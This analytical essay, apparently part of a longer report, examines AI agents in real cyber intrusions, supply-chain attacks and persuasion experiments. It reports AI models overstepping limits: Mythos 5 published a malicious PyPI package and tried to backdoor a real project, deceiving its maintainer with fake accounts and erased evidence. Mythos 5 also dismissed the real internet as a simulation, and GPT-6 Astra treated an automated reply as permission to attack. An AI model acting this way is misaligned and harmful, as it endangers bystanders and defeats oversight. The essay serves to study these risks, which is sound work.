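*ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) puts NorForge's averages across all the hackers it watched at about $5 a task, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%, which again comes to about $50 per success. This one operator accounted for 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects that NorForge tracked, according to *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* (2026), so the averages don't independently confirm the operator's figure.

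The $50 estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. NorForge had no billing data, and the figure covers only the AI, leaving out costs such as the operator's time and turning access into money. Nobody has independently confirmed every breach. If only half were real, the success rate falls to about 4% and the cost per breach rises to $100. But even if only one of the 1,200 attempts had succeeded, that breach would have cost $5,000 in tokens, which could still be a bargain if it led to a shop's payment system.

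Failures matter much less at these prices than they would to a human burglar. About eleven of every twelve attempts failed, but those failures cost the operator only about $4,600. The 100 successes alone took some 2,300 hours of agent time, more than a full-time employee works in a year, though a person might need more or fewer hours for the same job. At the same rate, a million dollars would buy 20,000 breaches, although an attacker spending that much would presumably run short of weak sites or be noticed by defenders first.

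The actual losses are much less clear. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* describes the goal as lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which the operator could later use to steal money. Reuters identified some of the victims but could not establish how much data, if any, left the breached sites. The farm machinery maker Deere had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, SharkNinja said the agents had entered a separate site used only for product support, and the engine maker Cummins was looking into a possible attack on a supplier's website. A breach in this campaign usually meant running commands on a web server, which is an early stage of an attack like the one in AISI's simulated office. We therefore can't read the 8% as the share of company networks that agents could take over.

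The agents' work was skilled. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel open to the internet. They discovered a subtle flaw in it and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had made the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, said it was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond amateurs who run other people's tools. He had assumed such agents would need some supervision.

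### A server that turned patches into attacks

When a software company fixes a flaw, it publishes the corrected code, and anyone can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. Customers who haven't installed the fix then become easier to attack. Skilled attackers have long made this comparison by hand.

In November 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had found a server on which AI developed and launched attacks. The server ran a framework that Google calls exploit_agent, which used several language models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* says the framework compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a fix to look for the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it. No person approved the individual attacks, but people built the system and supplied the models. They apparently also chose the kinds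 of sites to target, since the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop". eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* notes that, as recently as September, Google had not observed an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

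What exploit_agent achieved is less clear. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not name or count the victims and did not clearly tie the stolen data to an attack that the AI had written. Other scripts on the server could have been involved. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went a little further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the attacker had automated the process up to and including unauthorised access to organisations. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, referred only to an "attempted break-in". A comment in the server's configuration called the system a pilot, which suggests that its operator was still testing it. Google sells security products and advertised them alongside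 the findings.

After two flaws in PaperCut's printer-management software were disclosed in August 2026, security researchers had working attacks within a day, according to Kumari in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*. GreyNoise then tracked an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents to develop and test attacks on PaperCut servers. The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in just under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Once the wider campaign began, the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

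The findings from GreyNoise, where Rudis works, don't refute what he said in 2025, because the flaws were public and the attacker mostly gained speed. But it is now harder to describe those who benefit as a tiny fraction of attackers.

### ARTEX, and how often attacks succeed

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free framework that lets AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that companies use to check their own security. Its developer released it in July, and criminals and state-linked groups were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

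ARTEX connects to whichever model the user chooses. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, partly because these showed no observable safeguards when a request looked like a penetration test. The Cairn operator seems to have used one too, through Claude Code. Criminals have been getting into real systems with models much cheaper than the frontier models that produced AISI's best results.

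The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copied it, and researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles open to the internet in early November, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*.

Several of these campaigns have figures for both attempts and victims. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives them for two groups that used ARTEX: Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with China and which attacked customers of the software company ConnectWise, and Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group tracked by the security company CrowdStrike. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the last campaign in the table, in which an operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai worked partly by hand and partly with an agent.

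| Campaign | Targets tried | Targets entered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn operator | over 1,200 websites | over 100 | about 8% |
| Storm-0940 | over 2,250 customer accounts | at least 162 | about 7% |
| Vapor Panda | over 200 organisations | at least 9 | about 4% |
| Zhuhai operator | over 460 | at least 14, all by hand | about 3% |

Infosecurity Magazine writes that the ConnectWise compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customers, but News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication". The lower count of 162 is therefore the better measure of success.

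The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a target is a website in one row and a whole organisation in another, and investigators probably missed some victims. In every row most attempts failed, but three of the campaigns still did a lot of harm or gained a lot of access.

### Whether the agents had to outwit anybody

These four intrusions mostly required knowledge of software, such as which systems an organisation runs, which flaws they have and what an error message means. None required the agents to know anything about the physical world. The espionage campaign involved some deception, but it was the operators who deceived Claude.

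An agent can adapt to an obstacle without having to model a person. Unit 42 recovered the record of a May 2026 session in which the Zhuhai operator's agent, running on a DeepSeek model, tried to exploit a flaw and failed because the target's settings ruled it out. The agent then compared ten other product families, chose a more popular one and sampled about 100 of 25,209 exposed systems in China. This was sensible, and Unit 42 found no further instruction telling it to do so. But the systems it examined did not react to it, and whether the attack could work depended on how they were already set up. A login requirement eventually stopped this attempt too.

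If defenders do respond, an attacker can either stay hidden, which requires some idea of what they will notice, or finish before they can react, in which case speed can replace foresight. The FBI similarly describes ARTEX as a tool whose noisy traffic may set off alarms but whose speed leaves little time to act on them. The PaperCut attacker was faster still, taking 26 seconds, which is too little time for a security team to discuss a response.

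Agents in the Cairn campaign spent most of a day probing each site they eventually entered, so speed doesn't explain their success. Somebody should have had time to notice and block them, and the most likely explanation is that few of those sites had anybody watching. The Hugging Face attack lasted until its third day, which also gave defenders time to respond, but the exposed credentials and software flaws it used were there before it began. These successes are evidence that agents can beat unattended systems and slow defenders, but not good evidence that they can beat an alert opponent who changes tactics.

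The opponents who did adapt were mostly AI companies. Anthropic itself detected the espionage campaign. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked the Zhuhai operator's requests, and it later disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. A person was making the attacker's decisions in that case too.

### Known methods and weak targets

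A skeptic can make a strong case from this evidence. Nothing in the four intrusions was new in kind. Google itself says that attackers still use stolen credentials and unpatched systems, and that the agents' advantages are speed and scale. The targets were weak, and an ordinary login requirement was enough to stop an agent. Google also says that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Much of their output doesn't work. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of useless AI-written attacks appeared online. Costello thinks that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, targeted operations. Most of the alarming reports come from companies that sell security or AI.

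The Zhuhai operator is the skeptic's best example. Working by hand, he took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, but his agent's attacks all failed. When he then told the agent to start a file server, it did so in his home directory, which exposed his tools, target lists and attack logs to Unit 42. This is the failure LeCun describes, in which an agent acts without predicting the result. It happened on a computer, where language models should be at their best. Unit 42 argues that the attacks narrowly failed and that weaker settings would have let the agent in. That may be right, but the same argument could be made about any failed break-in.

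Most of the skeptic's points are true, but they support the first claim. If agents can get into a hundred sites with familiar methods and without outwitting anyone, then this kind of harm requires very few of the abilities that language models lack. Stealing records also harms victims just as much when the method is unoriginal. The harm is already serious by ordinary standards. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations that yielded about 8.2 million records, mostly with the help of ARTEX. The Israeli security company Gambit documented another spree by AI agents in September, in which they breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

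These break-ins are evidence against the skeptic's strong position, but they barely weaken the fallback position. Damage from the 8.2 million Korean records would have to average about $12,000 per record to total even $100 billion. Criminals could carry out many more break-ins like these without causing anything close to a catastrophe.

Skeptics usually treat the remark about stealth with too little caution. The known cases probably make AI agents look noisier than they are, though no one knows by how much, because researchers learn most about careless attackers. Fagerland could watch the Cairn operator because the control panels were open to the internet, Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Unit 42 got its evidence from the misplaced file server. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve, but Irregular's tests give no sign of a rapid change, since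 GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection.

Agents entered weak systems, but some of the organisations they attacked were not weak, so "weak targets" is also a misleading description of the victims. One attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against three of South Korea's largest banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The FBI says that ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems, such as supplier portals, staff tools and old services, that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. A large company may have hundreds of these and defend only the important ones well. It also depends on suppliers whose security it doesn't control. A single compromise at ConnectWise exposed many of its customers to attack in this way.

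## AI agents that tampered with shared software

An attacker who gets into a supplier's systems can also alter the software that the supplier sends out. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims through software they already trust. Programmers usually take much of a program from shared components. Many of these are open source, which means that anyone can read the code and propose changes. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. If the maintainer accepts a harmful one, the next release carries it to everyone who uses the component or a program built on it. Many computers install such updates automatically.

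Suppose that a component has 100,000 users, that a fifth of them install a new release before anybody notices a problem, and that only one attempt in a hundred to slip something into it succeeds. The expected number of victims per attempt is

0.01 × 0.20 × 100,000 = 200

The Cairn operator, who attacked online shops one at a time, averaged about 0.08. I invented the numbers here, and popular components tend to get more scrutiny, but the numbers explain why attackers accept a low chance of success.

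The attacker usually has to write code that looks useful but hides something harmful, and then persuade a maintainer to accept it. This takes some understanding of both software and people, so it is a broader test of the first claim than the break-ins, where agents hardly had to deal with people.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The standard for comparison is a human operation against XZ Utils, a set of free compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained them. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 published a release with a backdoor, a hidden way in that could have let its owner run commands on a vast number of servers.

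Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. By then the release had reached mainly test versions of Linux and a few frequently updated editions. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

The code was clever, but most of the effort went into winning trust through more than two years of largely genuine maintenance work. To do the same, an AI agent would have to win a real maintainer's trust and then get harmful code into a release that people use. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has done parts of this.

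### A malicious package that ran on 15 systems

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional company's network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises. The models also ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its public products.

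Two of the incidents were ordinary break-ins. In the third, Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, so Mythos 5 published a malicious one under that name on the real PyPI and waited for the company to install it. The malicious package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them, at a security company, leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

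Anthropic later concluded that the 15 systems that installed the package within an hour probably all belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to check them. The case therefore provides little evidence about how far such a package would spread among ordinary developers. It also provides little evidence about social skill, because Mythos 5 didn't have to persuade a maintainer of anything.

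The incident is better evidence of persistence. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 of nearly 1,900 actions and published the package at around action 1,400. In between, it looked for an email provider that PyPI would accept and a phone number, and tried to find money to pay for the number. Like the Hugging Face attack, this suggests that language models can plan, although a sensible person would have stopped much sooner.

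Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this as an honest mistake and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. After further tests, Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. This suggests that it could recognise the real internet but mostly explained the evidence away. Anthropic has also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude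 Opus 4.6.

### A maintainer who refused the code

AISI had a similar problem the same month. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had made 122 runs on two cyber ranges, and agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt specified which networks were in scope but not how the agents could use the internet.

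The worst case was a 34-hour effort by a Mythos 5 agent, described in The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). While searching the internet for anything connected with the exercise, the agent found an open-source project whose name happened to match one of the exercise's themes. This led it to a second developer, who also had no connection to the test. The agent concluded that if it altered the software one of them maintained, a machine inside the range would install the new version. It then proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code.

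When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its proposed change to remove the evidence. It used a second account to claim that an independent user had checked the code and found nothing wrong, then thanked that account from the first. It also sent files and messages to the developers under invented names. The maintainer still refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

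Using fake supporters resembles the pressure put on Collin, but Jia Tan had spent months being useful first, while Mythos 5 offered one bug fix and then argued. A stranger who vouches for code that somebody has just called malicious isn't very persuasive, so this is better evidence that Mythos 5 was willing to deceive people than that it was good at it.

The agent also misunderstood the network. No machine in the range was going to install the altered software, so the attack could not have solved the exercise even if the maintainer had accepted the change. It would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who downloaded its installers. This case fits LeCun's complaint that agents can't predict the results of their actions, but here the bad prediction made the agent more dangerous to bystanders.

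Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. As The Hacker News points out, these are counts rather than rates, and most of the 17 belonged to one agent's campaign. Counting runs is fairer. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, which leaves nine for Mythos 5:

Mythos 5: 9 / 43 ≈ 21%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 / 35 ≈ 3%

Even these rates are hard to compare, because AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions, and the runs weren't independent. Without being told to, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This crude handover may matter more in the long run than the rates. An operation like the one against XZ Utils lasts far longer than any single agent's session, so a group of agents would have to hand over identities and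 unfinished work to carry it out.

### GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation

AISI next tested whether OpenAI's models would do something similar in a simulation, where they could not reach real people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the scope of the test. AISI used a pre-release version of Astra and switched off OpenAI's filters designed to block such activity.

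Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the run began when an agent had most reason to look for another way in. This is another reason not to expect Astra to attack software maintainers in 29% of its ordinary programming jobs.

Astra acted more like Jia Tan. It sent harmless contributions first and used other invented identities to post supportive comments. The simulated reviewer approved the malicious code. But a simulated reviewer may be much easier to fool than a person, and the only real maintainer known to have faced this kind of pressure from an agent refused.

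AISI then tightened the instructions, telling the model to stay within a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. The two older models did not ask for permission.

According to AISI, the main weakness of the results is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. A model that thinks nobody is real might attack more freely than it would outside a simulation. This is only partly reassuring, since Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems.

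OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both sets of results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. If so, OpenAI's 0% is weak evidence of what Astra will do when it has failed at a hard task and finds a forbidden way to finish it.

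### Ability and inclination

The 29.2% figure combines how often Astra tried with how often it succeeded when it tried:

P(completes an attack) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

Astra succeeded in 29.2% of its runs, which is also its success rate per attempt if it tried every time. If it tried in only half of its runs, it succeeded in about 58% of its attempts. GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it couldn't carry out such an attack or that it never tried.

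An AI agent's inclination to attack matters a great deal for accidents but much less for crime, because a criminal can order the attack. Astra would presumably have succeeded under orders in the runs where it succeeded unasked, so 29.2% is roughly a minimum for its ability in that simulation with its safeguards off, though not for its success against real maintainers.

Replays of the AISI incident are a better measure of a model's inclination to attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the run. Three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Those models may have been just as able to write the code, so being able to carry out such an attack doesn't seem to make a model likely to attempt it.

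Warnings had mixed effects on Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI run with a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* says that when AISI replayed its own incident and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attack did not fall, and Mythos 5 would go ahead even after agreeing that doing so was harmful.

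Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often to be relied on. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic says the filters on its generally available models would have blocked the original attack. Criminals can avoid such filters by using models that anyone can download and modify. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best of these were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, downloadable models should match the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, between October 2026 and January 2027.

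The known effects so far are small. One package ran on 15 scanners and led to one company's database, and the attempt on a real maintainer failed. These cases support the digital half of the first claim fairly well and the social half only weakly. On the third claim, none of the AI attacks came close to a catastrophe, but NotPetya, which spread in 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, shows how much damage the same mechanism can do.

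### What review, signing and reproducible builds can stop

A maintainer can sign a release with a secret digital key, which lets users check that it came from the key's holder and hasn't been altered since. This stops an outsider from swapping in a different file, but it doesn't help when the attacker holds the key, as when Jia Tan signed the malicious XZ releases. Signing also wouldn't have exposed Mythos 5's package, because that package did come from the account that published it.

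Reproducible builds guard against tampering while source code is being turned into a finished program. Developers set up this process so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical result, which lets independent users detect whether somebody added something. But if the harmful code is already in the source, everyone's build will include it and the results will still match. In the XZ case, part of the attack was in the release package but missing from the public repository. Comparing the two would have helped, but rebuilding from the package alone would not.

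Neither method can tell whether the code itself is harmful, which is why so much depends on review. Review worked in the AISI incident, where a member of the public opened the suspect code in an isolated environment and the maintainer refused it. AISI nevertheless warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on human vigilance. Agents could also try many projects at once. If each of 100 maintainers had an independent 1% chance of accepting a malicious change, the chance that at least one would accept it is

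1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Maintainers can warn one another, and reused names or code make later attempts easier to spot. Requiring a second reviewer also helps. If each reviewer independently misses one malicious change in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. That protection disappears if the attacker has become one of the reviewers, as Jia Tan did.

Users can also wait before installing new releases. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, so a developer who waited a day would never have received it. The slower-moving editions of Linux avoided the XZ backdoor for much the same reason. But many releases fix security flaws, and researchers had working attacks on PaperCut's software within a day of learning about its flaws. Users who delay every update by a week therefore give attackers a week to use the flaws that the updates would have fixed.

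## AI against expert persuaders, and how well models predict people

Mythos 5 failed to talk a real maintainer into accepting its code, but that was one agent arguing with one programmer after a bystander had already raised the alarm. Measuring how persuasive language models are takes thousands of conversations, and skilled people to compare the models with. These experiments bear on the social half of the first claim, that digital and social harm needs little of what language models lack. A model would need a good social world model if it could persuade people only by working out what each of them believed, and a skeptic could reasonably doubt that it had learned one from text. That doubt matters much less if the model can persuade people without one.

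### Debaters, canvassers and a pound to give away

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unpolitical, and the extra shift in average agreement, compared with that group, counted as the persuader's effect. (A shift of 8 points means that average agreement rose from, say, 50 to 58. It doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.)

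The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points. No group of humans came close.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
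| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders were skilled and motivated. The tournament started with 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers, who raise money for a living, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

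Coaching improved the debaters' performance by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, since a few brilliant individuals might not show up in an average. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average.

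In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and Claude increased it by 21.3p. Claude clearly had the larger effect, but the ratio of about three to one is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

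The stake was only a pound, which the participant had just received. At £140 an hour, a canvasser's ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and brought in less than 7p extra, so the result is not a forecast for the fundraising industry. But assessing the second claim, that digital and social ability arrives before physical competence, requires knowing when AI matched paid professionals. It had done so by May 2026 for one narrow kind of persuasion, by text and between strangers.

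### How much of the lead is speed

A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and told it to write messages of about the same length as theirs. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The difference in volume is larger than the length of a single reply suggests, because people also stayed longer with the AI. Multiplying words per reply by the average number of turns gives

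AI: 294 × 6.5 ≈ 1,900 words

coached debater: 59 × 4.7 ≈ 280 words

so a participant who met the AI read nearly seven times as much argument. More text also means more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

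That figure makes the explanation look simpler than it is. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. Each extra claim may persuade less than the one before, or the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive individually. Slowing the AI also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more claims from that of longer messages or quicker replies.

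The rules slowed the humans down by barring them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for an answer. A political campaign could give its staff a file of prepared replies, so the AI's lead over a well-organised human team would probably be smaller. But the AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world when it was slowed down, and someone using AI for harm would have no reason to slow it down.

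A persuader who can produce 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may not need to know which of them will impress the listener, just as the attacker who compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds didn't need to predict what their security teams would do.

### Model size, training and facts about the listener

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, larger set of experiments on what makes one model more persuasive than another. The researchers had 19 models talk to 76,977 people about 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

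| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion predictor, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

A model's size mattered, but less than the further training developers gave it after its initial training. The gap between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

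The persuasion predictor resembles the planning that LeCun thinks language models lack. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the predictor picked the most promising. This is the f in LeCun's formula, applied to people and run one step ahead. It helped weaker models a good deal, lifting one with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, so the strongest models persuaded people nearly as well without the predictor. The researchers suspect that those models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

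Facts about the listener helped the models least, adding an average of 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64). No version added a full point. Depending on the experiment, the models either received the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, or had learned from conversations labelled with nine further details such as age and party.

To see why this matters, split the effect of an argument m on a person i into two parts:

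effect(i, m) = g(m) + d(i, m)

Here g(m) is how well argument m works on average, and d(i, m) is how much better or worse it works on person i. A persuader who knows only g can still choose the argument that works best on average. One who also knows d can choose the best argument for each person, so personalization can gain only what those individual choices add. If they add 0.4 points to a typical effect of 9.4, a persuader loses very little by using the same argument on everyone and doesn't need a detailed model of each person.

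This result has two caveats. The models may have used useful information badly, in which case 0.43 measures their skill more than the value of the information. Also, even a model without a profile could read each reply before answering it. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, though they also contained more argument. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can persuade people without a profile of them, but it doesn't show that a model can do so without taking their replies into account.

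### What happened to accuracy

Automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer model to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

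The instruction also raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. A listener therefore heard at least nine inaccurate claims instead of about two, while the number of accurate claims roughly doubled.

False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and listeners couldn't tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. A propagandist thus gains little by telling a model to lie, and the model's mistakes do little to undermine its persuasion. This weakens the argument that unreliable models can't be dangerous, because an error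 that would ruin an attack on a computer network may not make a persuader any less effective.

### Persuading a target whose beliefs are hidden

None of these results shows whether a model can work out what another person believes, wants or intends, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Models often pass written tests of it. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it while she is away, and the test-taker must say where she will look for it. A model can answer correctly by learning that people look for things where they left them, without having a concept of belief.

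*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced MindGames, a persuasion game that is harder to pass that way. The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Revealing two of those four would win the target over, but revealing all four would lead the target to choose a different proposal. The persuader must therefore find out what the target knows and values, then reveal only the right facts.

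OpenAI's o1-preview did worse than people at this. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3, a later reasoning model. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values in some trials and had to ask about them in others. The first target was a simple program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. Later targets were people, who either played a role with assigned values or acted on their own values.

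| Target | Knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Humans succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | visible | 65% | 22% |
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person in an assigned role | visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person in an assigned role | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own views | visible | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own views | hidden | 43% | 37% |

The 6% is about as good as guessing. Suppose a persuader reveals n of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some. Two facts are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. The chance of success is

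P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

where the first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the bracket is the chance of then hitting both necessary ones. This reaches its maximum of 7.5% when n is 6. Against the program, o3 revealed 5.3 facts per game on average. People revealed 2.5 and asked more questions first.

When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it was three times as successful as the human persuaders, so it could work out which facts would change the target's choice. It failed when it first had to find out what the target thought. LeCun described working back from a desired reaction to the wording as close to language. On this evidence he conceded too much, because the task also requires finding out what the target thinks, and at least one strong language model failed at that.

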